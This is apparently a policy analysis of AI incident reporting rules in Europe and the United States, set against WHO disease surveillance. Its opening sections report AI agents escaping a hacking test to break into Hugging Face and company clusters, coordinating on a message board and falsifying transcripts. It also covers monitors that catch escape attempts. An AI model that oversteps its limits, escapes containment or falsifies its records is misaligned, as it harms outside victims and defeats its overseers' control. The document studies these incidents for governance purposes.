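Anthropic has improved its searches for escapes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts staff. The company also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no escapes from its own isolation software that had reached outside systems, though models had used some faulty settings. But a search for escapes could miss a model that misuses internet access the company has given it.

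### Models that no release test would reach

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never planned to release. The safety institutes' agreements and the American 30-day testing framework mostly cover models headed for release, so this one could have been built, used and retired without an outside test. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either.

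Testing came too late in any case, because the first signs appeared during training in May, when there was no finished model to give to an institute.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, shows a different weakness. Selected partners already had GPT-5.6 models, but the copies that took part in the attack ran with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. An institute that tested only the product could correctly report a low risk while OpenAI staff ran a much riskier version of it internally.

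The test conditions also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board. An institute that gave one agent at a time a few hours on solvable tasks might never see this behaviour.

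To close the gap, an outside body would need to know which internal models exist, what they can access and how many copies are running. Even an honest list from a developer could be incomplete, because OpenAI overlooked a version of its model for six days while trying to shut down the whole family.

### Which delays a central body could shorten

The easiest delay to shorten is the one between the victim's discovery of an attack and the developer's. On July 16 Hugging Face knew that an unidentified AI model had attacked it. If it had sent the technical traces to a common office, and every leading developer had checked them against its own systems, OpenAI might have recognised its server's name up to four days earlier. This would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps early enough to prevent agents from gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research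 clusters on July 19.

This does not necessarily require an international body. The two companies worked out what had happened the day they compared evidence, and they could have done so on July 17 if OpenAI had asked a different question. A list of contacts and an agreement to check for matches might provide most of the benefit. A central office would be more useful to victims such as the Philadelphia police, who would not know which company to call.

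Companies could also warn each other sooner. Anthropic disclosed its July incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had warned its competitors on July 5, when it opened its security incident, they could have started checking their own tests 16 days earlier. However, OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what had happened, and a company is unlikely to warn its rivals before its own management has been warned.

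A shared body would probably add most by comparing incidents across companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to keep systematic records and have the most serious cases investigated. OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, PYMNTS reported. A body that received every company's records in one format could notice that similar models were escaping from similar tests. It could also insist on dates, which are missing from much of the public record on both the German wiki and Anthropic's websites.

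The delay of more than 40 days inside OpenAI is harder to shorten from outside. A body that relies on reports learns nothing until someone in the company decides that an event is worth reporting. A strict rule would help a little. If one had required OpenAI to report every case of unauthorised internet access within three days, the team that saw it in May might have sent a report by the end of the month. But the body would also have received many trivial reports, and its staff might have dismissed this one, as OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed the June alert.

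Monitoring rights inside the company would offer more chances. Suppose that an inspector had seen the evidence in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and had a 20 per cent chance each time of recognising the danger and getting the test stopped. If the chances were independent, the inspector would have prevented the intrusion with a probability of

*1 − 0.8³ = 0.49*

The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because someone who considers the first warning harmless will probably think the same of the next. Still, the calculation shows why a second reader could be worth having even if they were no cleverer than the company's own staff.

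Such an inspector could not read everything. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the July experiments, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of their analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. The inspector would depend on automated monitors, probably the company's own. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved that monitoring after studying this incident, so it may do less well on the next one.

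The speed of the attack also limits what an outside authority could do. The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several server clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An international body that had to consult its members could not act that quickly, so someone on site has to have the power to stop a test, regardless of who checks afterwards that they used it.

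An international body would also struggle to obtain monitoring rights. The US government objected in September even to early British tests of finished models, and it would presumably be more reluctant to let foreigners monitor unfinished ones. An American agency would have a better chance, although the American testing centre's current agreements with developers are voluntary.

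## Incident-reporting rules in Europe and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose whom to tell about their models' break-ins, and when. Companies made similar choices in other cases in 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

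Reporting laws should leave companies less choice, but most are very new. In July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The White House announced a federal requirement on October 9, 2026.

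### Who must report what

| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers that signed the code | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | All AI companies |
| Trigger | "Serious incident" | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California | Security incident involving the company's models |
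| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Immediately |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Same as the Act | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal officials, through a system still in development |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None announced |
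| Can the recipient pass the report abroad? | Yes, to countries with a confidentiality agreement | Same as the Act | The law lists no foreign recipients | Apparently no provision for it | No rule announced |

Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, creates the European duty to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't list hacking, and although the European Commission has published guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches, Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding.

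The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and it is much more precise. A company that signed it has two days to make a first report if its model disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25. The deadline for a breach may be shorter than for a death because a breach may still be spreading when the company finds it.

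Latham & Watkins give the maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the Act sets the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission could not fine those providers until August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. From that date it could also demand access to models, but the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

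The three American states share one definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide into four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Even a required report need contain little more than the date and a short summary.

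The federal requirement is the broadest and has the weakest legal basis. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting a national security obligation for all AI companies but named no penalty, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still concluded that no federal law clearly required companies to report when a model breaks out. Large developers will probably comply anyway after the government's order against Anthropic in June, but a small company with no federal contracts has less reason to.

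### Whether the law covered the Hugging Face attack

Officials in California said the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Since nobody was hurt, only the deception category could apply. It requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer, that it did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and that the incident shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

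Arnold and Llerena thought that OpenAI's agents might meet the first two conditions. The agents had got around restrictions, although they may have been using every available means to finish the task, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The third condition was harder to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and fell far short of mass casualties. Outside investigators later found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception but does little to satisfy the third condition.

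The definition is also circular. The report is supposed to start an investigation, but a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk of catastrophe has increased, until somebody has investigated.

Lawyers disagree about whether European rules required OpenAI to report the attack. Fischer and Presta say the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, because it caused none of the listed harms. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare analysis, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI did have to report it but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

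One reason a similar incident might fall outside the reporting rules is an exemption for research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. In the Hugging Face case, selected partners already had versions of one of the two models involved. A developer would have a better claim to the exemption if the incident involved only a model it never planned to release.

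OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. It did not file a formal report about its agents' suspected activity on the software repository RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company. Even so, the different treatment of the two cases suggests that OpenAI still had considerable freedom to decide which incidents were serious.

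A notification is also only the first step. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of October 14. The Euronews report came 85 days after OpenAI announced its role. Fischer and Presta describe the AI Office's request as the opening of an investigation, which would be more serious than a request for information.

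### A break-in abroad with no injuries

Suppose a developer in San Francisco uses a model only for its own research. The model breaks into the network of a warehouse company in Brazil and copies some business files. Nobody is injured, the warehouse keeps running, and the developer discovers the break-in 60 days later while searching old records.

The federal requirement applies most clearly. The developer should tell federal officials immediately, so they would learn of the break-in on about day 60.

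In Europe, the developer could argue that the model was never on the market and that none of the listed harms occurred. If it has signed the code of practice and accepts the Commission's broader reading, it would report to the AI Office by day 65. Otherwise the AI Office might receive no report.

In California, the developer would probably conclude that it had no critical safety incident to report, for the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. From 2027, it would probably conclude the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. Their shorter deadline of 72 hours applies only to incidents that meet that definition.

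| Authority | Would it learn of the break-in? | Day |
|---|---|---|
| US federal officials | Yes, if the developer complies | About 60 |
| EU AI Office | Perhaps | 65 |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not | 63 if the definition applied |
| California | Probably not as an incident | 75 if the definition applied |
| Brazil's government | Only if the victim, the developer or another government chooses to tell it | Unknown |
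| Other governments | Only if one of the recipients shares the report | Unknown |

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the government of the country where the victim is. The warehouse company might report a breach under Brazilian law, but it may not know that an AI model was responsible, let alone whose. The US government could tell Brazil, and so could the AI Office if it had a confidentiality agreement with Brazil, but neither would have to. In the Australian case, too, the affected country's government depended on the developer's judgement about when to write and to whom.

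If the model had instead disabled a safety system and killed a worker, all three states would require a report, provided that the developer had lost control of the model. The EU's definition would also cover the death, although the developer could still invoke the research exemption. The rules therefore overlap most in the cases that governments are most likely to hear about anyway. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for mostly capturing events that the public would already know about.

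The example also shows that a stricter deadline achieves little when detection is slow. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours reduces the total from 75 days to 63. Finding the break-in after 30 days instead of 60 would reduce it to 45, even with the 15-day deadline. Detection also took up most of the delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and the police heard in early October. A 72-hour rule could therefore have saved only a few days.

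### Capabilities found in testing

All of these duties arise from something a model has done, and none requires a company to promptly report a capability found in testing. In the weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the discovery would not have counted as a reportable incident in California or the EU, and it would not count under New York's new rules.

Two rules require something close to a capability report, but on a slower schedule. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks, including evaluation results, before they put the model on the European market. These reports are useful for released models but don't cover models that stay inside the company. SB 53 partly covers those models by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic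 risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

By the shortest estimates, three months is most of the time open-weight models need to catch up with the leading models in hacking. The reporting duty also depends on the company having made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law doesn't set minimum standards for assessments, a company can reduce what it has to report by testing less. They recommend regular reports with minimum requirements, which would also reduce the pressure on companies to rush tests before a launch.

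The states' category for deception excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A developer that catches its model deceiving in a test built for that purpose therefore has no incident to report, though it may have one if it finds the same behaviour by accident. The exclusion spares companies from filing a report every time a test works as intended, but it also keeps some of the best evidence out of the reporting system.

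American federal policy relies mainly on the government's own testing. Besides the voluntary 30-day testing period, the executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that companies cannot opt out of this process. But a company could still withhold an internal model.

Companies could feasibly send a government a simple report within a few days of a model crossing a capability threshold in their own safety frameworks. The main objection is that this would punish companies with strict thresholds and good tests, since they would have the most to report. A regulator could limit the problem by setting a few thresholds itself. It would also need to protect the reports, because attackers and competitors would want to know what an unreleased model can do.

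### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is responsible for the federal reporting system. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period in which it must work out how the government should handle advanced AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

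Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, has the job of building the system through which companies will warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's leaders as telling companies at a meeting that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. The leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules there, so the warning came without a formal reporting procedure.

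Part of the missing detail came the next day in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition applies during development and testing, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

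This is a much better trigger than those in the state laws. It would cover the hypothetical break-in in Brazil, and probably the unauthorised internet access that a team at OpenAI noticed in May. It does not require anyone to prove deception or predict a catastrophe. However, it would not cover a dangerous capability that a model shows in a test while following instructions, and the practices are voluntary.

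Companies may also hesitate to write honest reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. According to act legal, the European Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and openly.

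The Super Intelligence Force took up this idea at a meeting on November 12, but accounts differ on whom it wants to protect. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) cites a statement from the administration about letting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that the force advised agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Constantin's account has the better source. Both groups could receive protection, but they need it for different reasons, because a bank would be reporting an attack on itself and an AI company would be reporting harm done by its own model.

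Even on the broader account, the protection would be limited, because advice to federal agencies does not bind courts, state attorneys general or the European Commission. A company that fears a lawsuit from a victim would gain little from it. Too much protection would also be harmful, since a company that faces no consequences for an incident has less reason to prevent the next one. A reasonable compromise would protect the contents of a prompt report from use in enforcement but leave the company liable for the harm itself.

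Constantin reports that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets American companies share information about threats without breaking surveillance laws, expires in December 2026.

### Sharing without a legal duty

Companies can also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Unlike the incident laws, the agreement expressly covers capabilities. Members could also respond faster than any government, because those that receive a warning can check their own models the same day.

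However, members choose what to share, and neither the leading Chinese developers nor the victims belong. The US government set up a separate group in July 2026 to let AI developers and essential service providers exchange information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This group helps an American power company but probably not a Brazilian warehouse.

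In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. The format does not oblige anyone to send a report, and because it covers AI incidents of every kind, it captures little about details such as how a model escaped from a test. It does make patterns across different companies' incidents easier to see.

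Recipients have started to look for such patterns. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office presented a survey of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its advisory forum in November. The survey can only include what companies have reported or outsiders have found.

### Several reports or one

From 2027, a large American developer could have to report a serious incident to federal officials immediately, to New York and Illinois within three days, to the AI Office within five days and to California within fifteen. The people who know most about the incident would be writing these reports while trying to contain the model.

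Duplication would be easier to justify if each rule caught incidents that the others missed. Suppose that an ambiguous incident has a one in four chance of meeting a given state's definition. With three independent definitions, the chance that at least one state would receive a report is

*1 − 0.75³ = 0.58*

With three copies of one definition, coverage stays at about 0.25. The numbers are invented, and officials in different states could interpret the same words differently, which would raise coverage a little. But the three states have mostly copied one another's definition, so they miss mostly the same incidents, and the second and third reports add work but little coverage. The European and federal definitions differ enough to be worth having separately.

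A single strict rule could in theory be enough to keep everyone informed. Once a company has written a full report for one authority, it can send it to others with little extra work, and a company that expects the news to spread may prefer to publish it. The Hugging Face case partly supports this, because OpenAI's public reports gave California and every other government far more information than the state's law would have required. But OpenAI published them voluntarily, after the victim had already announced the attack. Authorities that receive confidential reports are less free to share them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for limiting what agencies can share from companies' assessments of their internal models, even though the federal government may be the only body able to act on that information.

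The EU has the clearest legal route for sharing reports across borders. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality agreement is in place. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States should use this route, because the AI Office may receive information that matters to American security. The route requires a separate negotiation with each country, and countries with no AI regulator may find it hard to qualify.

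To reduce the burden on companies, Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting them send a simple notice first and the details afterwards when a full report would interfere with containing an incident. The notice could use the federal definition of a control incident, follow the OECD's format and go to every authority at once, including the government of the country where the victim is. Such a notice would have reached Brazil on the same day as Washington, without any government having to decide whether to pass it on.

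## Disease surveillance and the World Health Organization

None of the AI reporting rules requires a country to warn the rest of the world about a dangerous model, but nearly every government has accepted such a duty for dangerous diseases. The International Health Regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, by fixed deadlines. Many centres can detect an outbreak, including any clinic, laboratory or news site, but one official, WHO's director-general, decides whether it is an international emergency.

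Governments adopted the first version of the International Health Regulations in 1969 to stop the spread of six diseases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. That version did not cover new diseases. After SARS, a new lung disease, spread to 29 countries in 2003, governments rewrote the Regulations to cover any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause.

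### From a local report to a global emergency

Governments amended the Regulations again in 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reprints the passages that changed. The main steps are now as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess reports of an urgent event | National health authorities | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO if the event may be an international emergency | The same government | 24 hours after the assessment |
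| Answer WHO's questions about an unofficial report | The government concerned | 24 hours for a first reply |
| Try to agree on whether the event is an emergency | The government and the director-general | 48 hours |
| Declare an emergency | The director-general | None |

Officials use a decision instrument with four questions to decide whether to notify WHO. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, they notify WHO. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, officials must report even a single case without going through the questions.

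This threshold is deliberately low. A government must report an event that *may* be an emergency, without waiting to be sure. California's AI law sets a much higher threshold for deceptive models, because a developer has to report only if it concludes that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

WHO can also use reports from journalists, doctors or other countries without waiting for the government concerned to come forward, but it must ask that government to verify them before it acts. It then offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Until the 2024 amendments, this was only an option. WHO still has no right to send investigators into a country without permission.

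An international emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. If the director-general thinks an outbreak qualifies, he or she consults the government of the country where it began. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general must ask an emergency committee of outside experts for advice before deciding. If they agree, the committee only has to advise on what countries should do next. The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that also threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies in several countries.

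The declaration itself has little legal force. The recommendations that follow it are advice, and they lapse after three months unless WHO extends them.

If everyone used the full time allowed, a government would take three days to assess an event and notify WHO, and the government and WHO would take another two days to try to agree. Real outbreaks have taken weeks or months to reach that point. Most of that time usually passes before the first deadline starts to run, because that depends on somebody reporting something unusual.

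### Many detectors and one judge

Much outbreak detection happens outside government. ProMED, an email service that specialists have run since 1994, circulates reports from doctors and local news. GPHIN, a Canadian government system, has scanned the world's news for signs of outbreaks since the late 1990s. WHO verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001, and GPHIN had picked up 56 per cent of them first. WHO has since estimated that more than 60 per cent of first reports come from unofficial sources.

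These shares show who was first, but not how much time the early report saved. In late November 2002, GPHIN picked up Chinese reports of what turned out to be SARS, about 11 weeks before the Chinese government told WHO, but nobody recognised their importance.

Chan and colleagues (2010) directly measured how long outbreaks took to be discovered and reported, using 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009. The median time from the start to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the analysis by five years and found that progress had slowed. Both studies probably overstate the speed of detection slightly, since an outbreak that nobody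 discovers never enters the data.

The spread of the internet may explain part of the improvement. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found shorter reporting delays where people had better internet access and a freer press. This is only a correlation, and countries with a free press often have better clinics too. But it fits the way WHO works, because a government has less to gain from silence if a local newspaper will publish the story anyway.

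Having several independent detectors also protects against the failure of any one of them. When COVID-19 appeared, GPHIN had not sent an international alert for about seven months. ProMED published a warning on December 30, 2019, and WHO's own monitoring system picked up that warning the next day.

Early detection does not always make containment possible. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* examined the 2009 flu pandemic, in which laboratories in the United States and Mexico each held part of the evidence. If American laboratories had tested samples from California more urgently, the global alert might have come about a week earlier, around April 18, but the virus had already spread throughout both countries by then. If the two countries had not exchanged evidence, recognising the virus would probably have taken even longer.

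### Seven days, one day, seven days

In July 2021 health specialists proposed a standard for speed called the 7-1-7 target, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*. Under it, a health system should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete its early response within another seven days. The paper lists seven actions in that early response, including a first investigation and an analysis of who is falling ill.

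The target covers the five stages used here for AI. It measures time from when the outbreak emerges, so it includes the time before anyone reports the outbreak, a delay that the Regulations leave out.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied the target to past events in five countries. Median times were 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for response. Only a minority of events met all three limits, and the median response time means that at least half missed the 7-day limit for response. Bottlenecks were most common at the local level, including in clinics.

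Thailand has much more data. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. Health workers detected 85 per cent of them in time, notified the authorities of 73 per cent in time and responded to 83 per cent in time, but only 50 per cent met the whole target. If failures at the three stages were unrelated, the share would be

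*0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 = 0.52*

The actual figure is almost the same, so different outbreaks seem to go wrong at different stages. Even perfect notification would raise the share only to about 71 per cent.

Results also varied by type of event. For the most dangerous diseases, Thai officials met the time limit for detection in only 71 per cent of cases, but met the limit for notification in 95 per cent and for response in 99 per cent. None of the events in hotels met the full target.

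### Slow detection and slow decisions

The delays came at different points in four large outbreaks. The dates of the first cases are estimates, except for the SARS date, which China later provided.

| Outbreak | First cases | WHO learns of it | WHO's main alarm | Days until WHO learned | Days from then to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | November 16, 2002 | February 11, 2003 | Global alert, March 12, 2003 | 87 | 29 |
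| Ebola in West Africa | Late December 2013 | March 23, 2014 | Emergency, August 8, 2014 | About 85 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | Early December 2019 | December 31, 2019 | Emergency, January 30, 2020 | 21 to 30 | 30 |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | February 2026 | May 5, 2026 | Emergency, May 17, 2026 | 66 to 93 | 12 |

Much of the initial delay with SARS was a failure to notify. Health officials in Guangdong province investigated the disease in January 2003, but Beijing did not report it until February. Later that month, an infected doctor went from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to international travellers.

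Doctors in West Africa were slow to recognise Ebola, which they had no reason to expect there, and WHO was slower still to declare an emergency. Internal documents made public in 2015 showed that some WHO officials had worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The outbreak caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths. WHO took even longer to declare an emergency during the next large outbreak, in eastern Congo. Its emergency committee advised against a declaration three times before WHO made one in July 2019, nearly a year after Congo announced the outbreak.

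WHO learned of COVID-19 much sooner, through a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities and the ProMED warning. Several Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genetic sequence by early January, but nobody published it until January 11. WHO's emergency committee split when it met on January 22 and 23, and WHO waited another week to declare an emergency. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the director-general could have declared one by January 22. But the panel found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so declaring it eight days earlier might have made less difference than it should have.

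### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The amended Regulations came into force on September 19, 2025, according to WHO, and their first severe test began a few months later. On May 5, 2026, WHO was alerted to an unknown illness in Ituri province, eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The earliest suspected patient known at the time, also a health worker, had fallen ill on April 24 (WHO, 2026). AP's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing later showed the Ebola outbreak had started in February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

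The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples for Ebola, and all came back negative because its standard test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the rare species of Ebola causing the outbreak. Other samples had to be sent to the national institute in Kinshasa, which confirmed the virus on May 15. Many laboratories in the country relied on the same kind of test, so a second test at one of them would also have missed the virus. AI institutes that share test software similarly risk missing the same dangerous capabilities.

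There may have been earlier warnings. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, described four that their monitoring network, BEACON, had picked up in March and April:

- a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, next to Ituri, whose test results never became public;
- a death with bleeding in Kasaï, far to the west, followed by a negative Ebola test;
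- 35 cases and five deaths in Burundi, near the Congolese border, where tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing;
- three suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever in South Sudan, also with negative tests.

Each time investigators went to look, the first test results were negative or unpublished, and the public received no explanation. Bhadelia and colleagues don't claim that the cases belonged to the outbreak, and unexplained clusters are common in the region. Still, unofficial detection had partly worked, but nobody had a clear duty to keep investigating after a negative result. On May 22, WHO advised Congo and Uganda to keep a register of such alerts and the outcome of each (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

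The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on May 17, just two days after the laboratory result. No director-general had ever done so before convening the emergency committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on May 19 and agreed. The Regulations had never required the director-general to wait for the committee when the affected governments supported a declaration, as both did here, but WHO had waited by custom in earlier outbreaks.

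Officials already knew of 246 suspected cases when they confirmed the outbreak, about five times as many as when Guinea announced the West African outbreak in 2014, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). By December 2 there had been 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, and the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

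Uganda did far better. A private hospital admitted the country's first patient, who had come from Congo, on May 11, and a laboratory identified the virus four days later. By mid-August Uganda had counted 20 cases and two deaths, according to WHO (2026). WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised Uganda's rapid control of the disease and noted that the country had found no new cases since July 16.

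The comparison does not isolate the effect of early detection, because Ituri is a war zone with a mobile mining population, while Uganda received a few travellers rather than a hidden epidemic. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for this species. Still, the comparison is consistent with the Thai figures, in which detection was the weakest stage for dangerous diseases. Declaring the emergency two days after confirmation could not make up for the three months already lost.

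Some critics blame the delay on the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, and staff cuts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Others blame WHO, which knew of a suspected outbreak on May 5 but waited ten days for confirmation before announcing it. That wait probably did some harm, but most of the delay came earlier. The effect of the cuts is harder to judge. Better-funded monitoring might have detected the outbreak sooner, but the unsuitable test and the fighting would still have been obstacles.

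### A second body to sound the alarm

WHO is no longer the only body that declares health emergencies in Africa. In August 2024 a new variant of mpox, a disease related to smallpox, was spreading from Congo to its neighbours. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), an African Union agency, declared its first continental emergency on August 13. WHO declared an international emergency the next day.

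A second centre adds little speed if it is waiting for the same evidence as the first. In this case it saved one day, after doctors had known about the variant for around 11 months. The two bodies relied on largely the same data from the same Congolese clinics and laboratories, and WHO had announced a week earlier that it would convene its committee.

Africa CDC could still be useful when an outbreak threatens several African countries but seems too local to be declared a global emergency. It can also negotiate for vaccines and money for its members. A small drawback is that its figures may not match WHO's. When the 2026 Ebola outbreak became public on May 15, both bodies reported 246 suspected cases, but Africa CDC counted 65 deaths and WHO counted 80.

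### Why governments hide outbreaks

Reporting an outbreak can be expensive for the country that reports it. On November 24, 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron. Its scientists had found the variant in samples from earlier that month. Within about two days, Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. Dutch scientists then found the variant in a sample from November 19, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

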